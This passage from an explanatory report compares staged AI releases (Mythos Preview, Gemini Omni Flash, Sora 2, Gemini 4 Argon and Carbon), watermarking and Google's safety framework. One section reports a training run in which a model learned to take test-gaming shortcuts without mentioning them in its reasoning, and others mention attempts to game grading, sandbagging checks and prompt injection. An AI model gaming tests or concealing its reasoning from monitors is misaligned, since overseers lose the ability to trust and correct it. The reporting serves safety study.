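The choice was still sensible for the first few weeks, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects that hospital too. Anthropic also paid for some work on open-source software, added organisations in more than 15 countries, and later opened an application process. But it chose the criteria itself, and from June it expanded access in consultation with the US government, which let American organisations back in before foreign ones. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be a better home for such projects. An independent body would answer the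 objection more fully than adding more partners would.

Outsiders also have less chance to check claims about a model they can't use. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification, and AISI had early access so that it could provide this. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a clear advance, but Quinn stressed that AISI's tests couldn't show whether the model threatened well-defended systems. A few selected testers are much better than none, but they can't replace the thousands of users who quickly found Gemini's faults in 2024.

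Anthropic gave outsiders one way to check its claims later. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Attackers cannot learn anything useful from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April.

No such check exists for the judgements about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that version 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, but complained that the company hadn't made clear what test result would have crossed it. He disagreed on automated research, where he thought the model had crossed the threshold.

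## Gemini Omni Flash, 2026: releasing video while withholding speech editing

Google released Gemini Omni Flash to a very large audience on 19 May 2026 but withheld the model's ability to change what people say in a video. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic kept the whole model from the public.

Omni Flash takes in text, images, audio and video, and produces video with sound. It can also edit a clip through conversation. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* shows a user moving a violinist to a new setting, then asking for a camera angle over the musician's shoulder.

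Google acknowledges in the launch model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), that the model can change people's speech. This ability could make a real person appear to say something they never said, and Google writes that it is restricting it "for now".

### Sora 2 and permission to use a face

OpenAI had faced a similar problem nearly eight months earlier. It released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an iPhone app that people in the United States and Canada could join only by invitation.

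The app's main protection for real people was a feature called cameos. A user recorded their face and voice, and OpenAI used the recording to confirm their identity and reproduce their likeness. The user chose who could put them into videos, and could withdraw permission or remove a video.

This gave little protection to people who had never recorded a cameo. OpenAI tried to block videos of living public figures who hadn't recorded one, but it allowed videos of historical figures. After users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped depictions of him in mid-October at his estate's request. It also let representatives of other historical figures opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness also appeared without his permission, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards after he and the actors' union complained.

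OpenAI had to change its copyright rules even sooner. At first, Sora could show copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. The invitations limited the number of people who could misuse Sora without restricting what they could make. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was shutting Sora down.

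### Why Google held back speech editing

A fabricated sentence in a real recording is unusually convincing. The face, room and clothes are genuine, and viewers may remember the event. Only a few seconds of sound and some lip movements are fake, so a sceptical viewer has little to notice.

Such requests are also hard to filter by their wording. "Change her answer to yes" is harmless if an actor is fixing a bad take, but could be fraud if the clip shows a customer discussing a contract. As with photo edits, the model can't determine whether the person shown agreed.

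Withholding the ability from everyone avoids that judgement, but it also stops people from using it to translate their own videos or correct a mispronounced name. This is reasonable for a first release because users can still make most kinds of video. Google said only that it was still testing how to offer audio and speech editing responsibly. It didn't publish the tests or say what results would allow a release.

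The card also doesn't make clear whether Google trained Omni to refuse harmful edits or relies on each product to block them. Under "post-training mitigations", Google DeepMind lists filters in the finished products and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Neither changes the model's weights, so neither is post-training in the usual sense. The card doesn't mention supervised fine-tuning or RLHF for safety, though Google may have used them.

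If the block on speech editing is in the products, every access channel needs its own, as Grok's separate app showed. Google carried the restriction over to its API. *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer guide for version 1.1, states that the API doesn't support voice editing.

According to the guide, developers can also ask Omni to continue an uploaded clip, but they can't ask it to add dialogue if someone in the clip is talking. Omni uses up to the last ten seconds of the clip as context and tries to keep the audio consistent, so it would have a sample of the person's voice and could presumably generate new words in that voice. Omni is allowed to add dialogue when it continues a video it generated itself.

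Developers can give Omni up to three short reference clips showing what a person looks like, but the model doesn't use the sound in those clips. This version of the API doesn't accept separate audio references either, so developers can copy a face more easily than a voice.

Users can still make a person appear to say something they never said. Google DeepMind advertises that a user can supply a video and a picture of a character, and the new character will match the user's "motion and dialogue". Someone could film themselves speaking the false words and replace their face with another person's. The voice would not be the victim's, but strangers wouldn't know that if the victim were a private person.

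Developers could also start from a photograph. The API can animate a still picture and generate speech, and Google lists no general ban on making a person in an uploaded photo talk. It doesn't allow developers to upload and edit images of "certain recognizable people", which probably protects celebrities more than people who aren't well known. Google also filters prompts and finished videos. These filters may stop many such requests, but Google hasn't published how many they miss.

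### Checking that a face and voice belong to the user

Google did let people make videos with their own voice through a feature called Avatars. To create an avatar, a user records themselves and speaks a series of numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026).

The numbers make it harder to use an old recording of someone else. If the app chooses six digits at random each time, an old recording of six digits has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Google hasn't said whether the numbers change or how many there are.

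An impostor could use another AI tool to make a video of the victim reading the right numbers. To stop this, the check must also detect synthetic recordings. Google published no figures on how often impostors pass or how often the check rejects the real person.

GPT-4o's voice mode did not need an identity check because OpenAI limited it to preset voices. Google offered a more personal feature, so it had to verify users' identities.

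In September, Google extended the idea to audio with two text-to-speech models that let developers copy a voice "with consent verification". By then, Google was evidently willing to release voice copying where it could ask the speaker for permission. Getting permission is harder with an uploaded video, which may show several people, none of whom is the user.

| What someone wants to do | Google's rule |
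|---|---|
| Appear in a generated video with their own voice | Allowed after the recorded check, where avatars are available |
| Give speech to a character in a generated video | Allowed, subject to filters |
| Add dialogue to an uploaded clip of someone talking | Not supported in the API for version 1.1 |
| Change the words in an existing recording | Withheld at launch; not supported in the API for version 1.1 |
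| Copy a voice with the September text-to-speech models | Allowed with verified consent |

### Limits on length, age and region

At launch, Omni could make clips of up to ten seconds. The Next Web describes this cap as a deployment decision, not a limit of the model. The cap reduces the computation each request needs, but it does little to prevent deception, because a sentence like "I have decided to resign" takes about two seconds to say and anyone can join several clips in ordinary editing software.

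From August, Google also let developers extend clips by ten seconds at a time, up to a total of 40 seconds.

Google limits Omni in the Gemini app to adults with a paid plan, according to Agentpedia, a developer guide that cites Google's help pages. The free YouTube tools were also for users aged 18 and over, according to Digital Applied (2026). Under these rules, an adult can still upload a picture that includes a child.

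In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, developers can't upload and edit images of minors. Google's guide lists no equivalent rule for the rest of the world, though its filters vary by region and may still block such edits elsewhere. After Grok produced so many sexualised images, a clear worldwide rule would have been better.

In the same European countries, developers can't edit or extend uploaded videos of any kind, although they can edit videos that Omni made. According to Agentpedia, Google may also restrict avatars and video editing in the app by country.

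Google doesn't give a reason for these limits in the guide, but European privacy law is one plausible explanation. Like X's location-based blocks on Grok, the limits don't protect people from users elsewhere. Someone in Texas can still upload a video of a person in London.

### How SynthID and C2PA mark a video

Google adds SynthID to every Omni video. According to Google DeepMind, videos from the Gemini app, Flow (Google's filmmaking tool) and YouTube also carry Content Credentials, which are signed records that follow an open standard called C2PA. The API guide mentions only SynthID.

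A C2PA record is information attached to the file. It works in four steps:

1. The tool that makes or edits the video writes a record of what it did.
2. It computes a hash of the video, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the video since the tool signed it.

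This is strong evidence about a file that arrives intact. But recording the screen creates a new file without the record, and many websites remove the record when they process an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test used only one video, but it covered much of the route by which a fake reaches the public.

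SynthID instead puts its mark in the picture itself. One neural network makes faint changes to the pixels of each frame, and another detects the resulting pattern. Google designed the mark to survive cropping, filters, compression and changes in frame rate, so it should often survive an upload that removes a C2PA record.

An older and simpler kind of watermark helps explain how a mark can be invisible and still detectable. Suppose a developer makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker according to a secret random pattern. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the evidence from all the pixels. The strength of the result, measured in standard deviations from what chance would produce, is roughly

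$$z = \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the size of the change to each pixel, $N$ is the number of pixels and $\sigma$ is how much the pixels vary without that change. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels. If $a$ is 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and $\sigma$ is 20, then $z$ is 48. A value above 5 would almost never occur by chance. If someone crops the frame to a tenth of its area, $z$ is still about 15, provided the detector can align the remaining pixels with the pattern.

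SynthID's learned pattern is more complicated, but it also spreads the evidence across the picture. Casual editing removes some of that evidence, and a deliberate attacker can remove more of it by making small changes chosen to disrupt the pattern.

In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, an attack that needs no access to a watermark's detector. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant watermark they tested to 43%. They studied watermarks on still images, so the figure doesn't measure how often the attack would remove the watermark from Omni's videos. But it does show that a watermark can survive ordinary editing and still fail against a deliberate attempt to remove it.

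### What a mark can and can't prove

A SynthID mark is good evidence that an AI tool made or edited a file. It doesn't identify Google's model as the source, because OpenAI also puts SynthID in its images. It also doesn't show how much of the file is false. If someone asks Omni to brighten a genuine video of a protest, the result gets a watermark, just as a video of an invented protest would. A dishonest official could then point to the mark and dismiss the real protest as fake.

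C2PA can include more detail about an edit, but only if the tools involved record the details. A valid signature identifies who signed the record but doesn't prove that the events it describes happened. Neither system can establish that the people in a video agreed to appear in it.

A missing mark proves even less. Suppose half the clips someone checks come from AI tools, and 60% of those have a mark that software can still detect. If real clips never trigger the detector, the share of unmarked clips that are AI-made is

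$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

The check has reduced the suspicion from 50% to 29%, but a newspaper couldn't publish a clip on that basis.

People also need a convenient way to check videos. Google said in its launch post that users could verify Omni videos through the Gemini app, Chrome and Search. A later version of Google DeepMind's page for the model lists only the Gemini app as ready and the other two as "coming soon". Until they arrive, someone who sees a suspicious clip on a website has to think to check it in the Gemini app.

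### From Google's apps to other companies' products

Google released Omni through its own consumer products first. Developers and cloud customers got it six weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Omni Flash | Paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow; YouTube users at no cost from that week |
| 30 June | Omni Flash preview | Developers using the Gemini API and Google Cloud customers |
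| 27 August | Omni 1.1 Flash | The same business channels, with some new features in the apps |
| 5 November | Omni 1.2 Flash | Top-tier subscribers in the Gemini app, some free users of other tools, developers and cloud customers |

This order gave Google time to watch how people used Omni in products it controlled. Access was still broad, since anyone over 18 could use the model free on YouTube, whereas Sora was at first open only to invited users.

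The business version launched without audio input, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, whereas the consumer version launched with voice references. The API also doesn't accept system instructions for Omni, so developers can't use them to add their own safety rules or to encourage misuse.

When Google released Omni 1.1 Flash in August, it called the model generally available in the Gemini API. On the same day, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* listed it as a preview. Google didn't explain the difference, which may have more to do with the support it promises cloud customers than with the model's behaviour.

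### The evaluations Google postponed

Google published Omni's model card with the consumer release, an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card was delayed. But the card had no capability results. Google DeepMind promised to share evaluations of video generation, video editing and image generation when it released the model through APIs.

Developers got the preview on 30 June. Google DeepMind's card index dates the next listed update to Omni Flash's card to 27 August, about two months later. Agentpedia, which cites the August version, still lists "no public benchmarks" among Omni's limitations. The model's page advertises "exceptional results" in four kinds of video task, but that claim is not a substitute for benchmark scores.

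The evidence therefore suggests that Google missed its own deadline. It is less clear whether Google published the results later, in its 5 November card for Omni 1.2 Flash.

The missing quality scores also matter for safety. A test of how well Omni preserves a person's appearance during an edit would help outsiders judge how convincing its fakes could be. Consumers needed that information as early as developers did.

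The model card describes automated and human evaluations, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, and a review before release. Google tested for both deliberate misuse and failures during innocent use. Google doesn't report how often either produced a harmful video, or how often Omni refused a harmless request, and it never promised figures for these safety tests.

### What changed in August and November

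*Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) presented the August update as a set of creative controls for developers. Users could extend a scene, choose its first and last frames, or guide it with a short reference video. They could also make cheap low-resolution drafts and upscale finished videos to 4K.

Several of these controls help keep a character's appearance consistent between shots. That also helps people make fakes, as Nano Banana's consistent faces do. Google kept its limits on adding speech to uploaded recordings when it introduced the controls.

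Omni 1.2 Flash raised the limit for a single clip from 10 to 15 seconds. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that Google also promises more natural speech, better lip-syncing and edits that preserve what the user doesn't want changed. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to the expensive Ultra plan got the new model at first. But Google Vids, Google's video tool for work, offered 15-second clips at no extra cost, so the Ultra requirement was not much of a barrier to misuse.

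The new version is also 30% cheaper, as Nangia (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. A ten-second clip at 720p costs developers about $0.70, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). The low price helps small studios, but it won't stop many people from making a fake.

TrustList reports that Google would automatically redirect API requests from version 1.1 to version 1.2 starting on 3 December. Developers had four weeks to test version 1.2 before their products switched to it. Better lip-syncing is a reason to repeat the safety tests for an app that handles pictures of real people, and four weeks is a short time for a small company to do that.

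Neither announcement presents speech editing as a new feature. The guide for version 1.1 explicitly rules it out, and Oberoi's account of version 1.2 mentions better generated speech but not changing what people say in existing recordings. Google therefore probably still withheld the ability in early December, more than six months after launch. By then it had made the speech in generated videos more convincing, which also makes the remaining ways to fake a statement more useful.

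## Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, 2026: security defenders first, then paying users

With Gemini 4, its next generation of general models, Google briefly held back the whole model from most users, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. It had withheld only one ability of Omni Flash, though from all users. On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security teams, and 13 days later it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers. It then released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same two steps, again 13 days apart.

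| Date in 2026 | What Google released | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller security model | Members of the new Fairwind Program |
| 30 September | Argon, without safeguards against cyberattacks | Fairwind members and Google's own teams |
| 13 October | Argon, with those safeguards | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
| 28 October | Carbon | Security defenders |
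| 10 November | Carbon | A wider group of users |

*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was still using feedback from early testers to adjust its safeguards. It planned to start the wider release with paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

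Thirteen days is a short head start. If defenders fixed 5% of the remaining flaws each week, as in the earlier example, they would fix about 9% in that time. But defenders keep some advantage after the wider release, because the public version has guardrails that their version lacks.

### What Argon can do

Google says Argon can find critical software flaws, confirm them and patch them without human help. The security company Wiz uses it to scan public infrastructure at no charge. In one case, the model found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed it. According to Zorz, Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Keeping the name secret is sensible while hospitals are still exposed, but outsiders can't yet verify the discovery. If Google published a hash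 of the flaw's description, as Anthropic did for Mythos, people could check the claim later.

Wiz tested the model on probing live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon, a general model, did better than the specialised Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and demonstrating them. This comparison matters for the release decision because Google had restricted 3.8 Flash Cyber to Fairwind members four weeks earlier.

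Argon can also work for longer without stopping. Google raised the limit on a single response from 64,000 tokens to 1 million. At the introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, a full-length response would cost $10. Google plans to double the price later, but even $20 is little for an attacker who would otherwise have to hire a skilled person for several days.

### Who gets into the Fairwind Program

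Google opened the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes three groups that get priority:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
- operators of essential services, such as hospitals, telephone networks, power companies and banks
- companies whose software many others depend on

Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, argues that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window", which is essentially Anthropic's argument for Mythos. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview.

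Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page directs non-customers to Google Cloud's sign-up instructions. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical behaviour. Applying through Google Cloud gives Google a practical way to verify customers, but it also gives organisations a reason to buy Google's services. A hospital that uses another company's cloud has to open a Google Cloud account first, whereas Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview through three competing cloud platforms.

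Members may use the models for some work that would otherwise look like an attack, as long as the purpose is defence or academic research. They can stage an attack on a system with its owner's permission, take software apart to see how it works, and analyse malware.

The programme also has rules about who can log in:

1. The organisation can give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams. (Penetration testers attack their own employer's or client's systems to find weaknesses.)
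2. Each person logs in individually, using a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key. A fake login page can steal a password, but it can't make such a key work on the real site.
3. The organisation keeps track of which employees have access and how they use it.
4. It can't share, redistribute or sell access.

As with Mythos Preview, vetting users replaces blocking their requests. One stolen account or dishonest employee may be enough to defeat this safeguard. If each of the 650 partners had 20 users and one account in 1,000 fell into the wrong hands in a year, 13 people who should not have the model would get it.

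In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) describes the first users as a "select group". The headline's "guardrail-free" is too broad, because Riley and Zorz both report that Google removed only the cyber guardrails. A power company's security team doesn't need help with pathogens, so Google would have no good reason to remove the biological guardrails.

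Members do most of this work with CodeMender, a Google agent that finds flaws, writes fixes and tests them inside the customer's own cloud environment. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public Gemini models, so an organisation that Google turns away can still use the tool, but with a less capable or more restricted model.

### From a capability test to a release decision

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, describes how the company decides whether a model with dangerous abilities can go on sale. For misuse risks, the process is roughly as follows.

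1. **Define the danger.** The biological threshold is part of a wider one that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold uses the same phrase for help with high-impact attacks. In both cases, Google compares the model's help with a world that has no generative AI at all.
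2. **Assess the inherent risk**, meaning the risk without safeguards. Google tests the model with suitable tools and plenty of computing power, because an attacker may have both.
3. **Compare the results with the threshold.** If the model is clearly below every threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches an alert threshold, experts investigate further and Google prepares a response.
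4. **Add and test safeguards.** The options include safety post-training, monitoring, identity checks, account bans and paying people to report jailbreaks.
5. **Assess the residual risk**, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
6. **Write a safety case** if the model has reached a critical level. This is an argument, open to examination, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.
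7. **Accept or reject the risk.** An internal body reviews the residual risk and the safety case, and Google releases the model outside the company only if that body approves.

After release, Google may revise the assessment if incidents show that it was wrong.

The framework has no formula for residual risk, but a simple one makes the steps easier to follow:

$$H = n \times b \times u \times D$$

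Here $H$ is the expected harm in a year, $n$ is the number of groups that seriously try to misuse the model, $b$ is the share of those groups that get past the safeguards, $u$ is how much the model raises a group's chance of success, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. For the inherent risk, $b$ is 1.

Suppose 50 groups try each year, the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The inherent risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that stop 98% of the groups reduce it to 20. If the next model doubles $u$, the same safeguards leave 40 expected deaths, so they have to improve to keep the risk at 20.

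The two versions of Argon reduce different factors in this product. Guardrails reduce $b$, the chance that an attacker gets help. Fairwind's vetting is meant to reduce $n$ by keeping attackers away from the model. Google can therefore reasonably remove the cyber guardrails for some customers, as long as the vetting works.

Google can estimate $b$ by having testers attack the safeguards, and it can ask experts to judge $u$. It has much less evidence for $n$. According to the framework, its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it relies on expert estimates where tests can't provide an answer.

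The framework also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Google promises not to release a model whose residual risk is unacceptable, but it gives no example of a test result that would stop a release. The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying which body that is. Two careful people could apply these rules to the same evidence and disagree about whether to launch, and an outsider couldn't show that either had broken the rules.

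Google measures a model's danger against a world without generative AI, but it can judge the remaining risk against what other public models already offer. The second comparison makes Google less likely to refuse to release a model. If every developer reasons this way, the combined risk from their models can grow without any company judging its own contribution unacceptable.

The framework treats theft of a model's weights separately. Someone who steals them can train away the model's refusals and run it without filters, which would make $b$ equal 1 again. For models at the biological and cyber thresholds, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, though not necessarily against the most capable governments. Possible measures include background checks on staff with sensitive access and a security team that responds at any hour.

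### Why Google released Argon

Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's biological and cyber thresholds. It released the model, arguing that safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

None of the main Gemini models in the earlier cases had been in this situation. In spring 2025, Google warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the critical level for cyberattacks within months. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had reached only the alert threshold, according to an extract from its model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. For those models, Google could argue that even if someone defeated the safeguards, the model wasn't capable enough to help cause severe harm. It could no longer rely on that argument for Argon, so the safeguards had to be effective.

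The evidence of danger is clearest for hacking. Argon completed 12 of 12 simulated cyberattack scenarios, up from a previous result of 5. If the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with alert staff. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss as luck.

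A perfect score also means the test is no longer useful for comparing models. Carbon can't score higher than 12 out of 12, so Google needs harder scenarios to measure how much more dangerous a stronger model is.

Google can't run a realistic test of biological weapons risk from start to finish, because that would mean building a weapon, so it has to combine written tests with experts' judgement of the model's answers. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* also list a check for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If a model recognises a test and deliberately gives worse answers than it could, it will appear less capable than it is.

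Argon has layered safeguards that check both what users ask and what the model answers. Google's safety report assesses their coverage separately from their robustness against attack. Coverage is how many kinds of dangerous request a filter catches when users ask plainly, and robustness is how well it still catches them when users disguise them. A filter could have good coverage but poor robustness if, for example, it caught every plain question about a toxin but missed the same question inside a story.

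Outside testers also tried to jailbreak the biological safeguards. Their tests are better evidence than Google's own because the testers have no product to launch. But even if 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, and that limit wouldn't apply to an attacker with a technique the testers hadn't thought of.

For long tasks, Google adds monitors that watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it. A check on the final answer would come too late if the model had already attacked a website partway through the task. Google says Argon also resists indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI model to read and follow, better than any earlier model the company has released.

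Finally, Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. This goes beyond its framework, under which Google aims to inform governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Giving officials early access is also better than facing an order after release, like the one against Fable 5. But a voluntary review can't replace one required by law, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

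The safeguards are a reasonable basis for releasing Argon to the public, particularly because rivals' strong models were already available. The defenders' version is harder to judge because its cyber risk depends mostly on vetting and login security, and a jailbreak test provides no evidence about whether a partner's employee will misuse the model.

Google documented the public release more promptly than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its safety post appeared two hours after the announcement on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's index lists Argon's model card under the same date. Security teams, however, had been using the less restricted version since September.

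### A penalty that taught a model to hide shortcuts

Argon's monitors read the reasoning the model writes before and during its work, so they are useful only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally made a model's reasoning less reliable.

The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that recognises a programming task's test questions and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The penalty also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

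A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose the model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point when it is penalised. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The table gives the average score for each approach, depending on what Google penalises.

| What the model does | Penalty for taking the shortcut | Penalty for writing about it |
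|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and writes about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without writing about it | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Honest work scores best when the penalty applies to the shortcut itself, but a silent shortcut scores best when the penalty applies to writing about it. Reinforcement learning favours whichever responses avoid the penalty, and leaving out a sentence is easier than solving a hard problem, so silent shortcuts become more common even if the model never plans to deceive.

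The better penalty works only if the developer can recognise a shortcut from the work itself. If a grader finds shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning, penalising them has the same effect as penalising what the model writes there. Google says this is why it doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

The exact percentages come from one accidental run, not planned experiments, so they may not apply to other models. The result is still a strong warning, because anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, training changed what the developer was using to check the model.

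Google has a practical reason to protect this evidence. The framework sets a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". If Google finds the remaining risk too high for its own staff to use such a model for sensitive work, one possible remedy is to monitor the model's reasoning. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by the end of September, according to Riley, and its agents were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for one of Google's operating systems. Those changes had to pass audits and tests before Google used them.

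Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading. Google also checked whether its models were speeding up AI research enough to create new risks, and found no significant acceleration of the whole process. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Google's critical level for this risk depends on whether progress has already become substantially faster than in the past. Measuring acceleration is easier than predicting it, but a model reaches this level only after the acceleration has begun.

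### Little visible attention to images, audio and video

Google reports that Argon scored 91.7% on LVBench, a test of long-video understanding, and describes this as the best result so far. The safety report, however, is mostly organised around types of severe harm. It is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Subject | Length in pages |
|---|---|
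| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 12 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Harmful manipulation | 15 |
| How well the safeguards against misuse work | 8 |
| Loss of control | At least 30 |

The headings in the sections on misuse and its safeguards don't mention images, audio or video, though some of the tests may still use them. No section is devoted to whether Argon's biological safeguards work as well on a photograph as on a typed question.

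That question matters in practice because someone could photograph laboratory equipment and ask what to do next, or put a forbidden request in a screenshot. A long video gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. A text-only filter will miss all of these unless another part of the system first converts the pictures and sound into words. Text-only safety examples failed with Gemini 1.0, so Google has good reason to publish separate results.

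Google also spends only eight pages on safeguards, the most important part of the argument. It spends nearly twice as many on manipulation, a risk whose threshold its own framework describes as exploratory.

### Carbon and its missing model card

Google introduced Carbon 15 days after Argon's public release. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Google had released Argon in stages because these same abilities made it risky.

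On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for Carbon. By then, defenders had been using the model for 26 days, and the wider group for 13. The index listed Argon, but that card was dated 13 October, before Carbon came out. It also had an entry for Omni 1.2 Flash dated 5 November, so Google was still adding to the index during those weeks.

Google may regard Carbon as a version of the same model. Under the framework, two versions count as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so Carbon would not automatically need a full new assessment if it met that test. The rule saves work for small updates, but Google presented Carbon as its "next frontier model", which makes it hard to treat as a small update.

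Google would need to re-examine Argon's safety case for Carbon even if both models came from the same training run. In the simple formula for residual risk, a model that is better at hacking has a larger $u$, so safeguards that were just good enough for Argon might not be enough for Carbon. Google may have done this before 28 October. A model card published on 10 November would have let the new users see the result.

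## Who gets access first, and how safeguards differ between app, API and cloud

The eight releases differ in who got access first, what the developer held back and how long others had to wait. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security teams first, but in 2024 it released Gemini's image generator to users in most countries at once.

| Release | First users and channel | What the developer held back | Wait for wider access |
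|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Users of the Bard chat app outside Europe (Pro only) | Ultra, the largest model | One week for developers to get Pro; two months for app subscribers to get Ultra |
| Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | Free users of the chat app in most countries | Nothing, until Google paused the feature after three weeks | Six months for subscribers to get it back; longer for free users |
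| GPT-4o, May 2024 | ChatGPT users and developers, with text output only | Voice and image generation | About five months for developers to get live speech; ten months for ChatGPT users to get images |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | AI Studio users and paying app subscribers | Access for free app users | Four days |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | All Grok users, including on X | Nothing, until xAI restricted it in January | None |
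| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More than 50 selected organisations, through Anthropic's API and three cloud platforms | The whole model | Nine weeks for the public to get Fable 5, with filters |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | App subscribers and YouTube users | API access, and changes to what people say in a video | Six weeks for developers and cloud customers; speech editing probably still withheld in December |
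| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Vetted security teams, through Google Cloud | The whole model | 13 days for the public to get a version with cyber safeguards |

Consumers usually got access first to models that generated pictures, speech or video. ChatGPT users got GPT-4o's image generation before developers did, and Omni Flash reached YouTube six weeks before the API. Imagen 2 was an exception, because Google offered it to cloud customers in December 2023, about seven weeks before adding it to its chat app.

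A developer that releases a feature first in its own app can withdraw it quickly, as Google did with Gemini's ability to generate images of people, but the feature may still reach a large audience.

General-purpose models have not reached consumers and developers in a fixed order. Google put Gemini 1.0 Pro in its chat app a week before developers got it, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro to AI Studio users and app subscribers on the same day. In 2026, Anthropic and Google gave Mythos Preview and Argon to organisations first because the models were good at hacking, and companies' security teams are easier to vet than members of the public. Google still releases less dangerous models through many channels. The model card for one of them, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists a consumer app, business products and developer tools, and reports that the model reached none of the critical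 capability levels.

The longest waits were mostly for abilities that can imitate real people. Google took six months to restore pictures of people and has withheld speech editing for even longer, but it held back Argon for 13 days. This seems backwards, because a cyberattack on a hospital can do more damage than a fake video. Competition probably explains much of the difference. A company that withholds its best general model can lose customers to a rival within weeks, but few customers will leave because Omni can't change what someone says in a video.

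### Filters that customers can change

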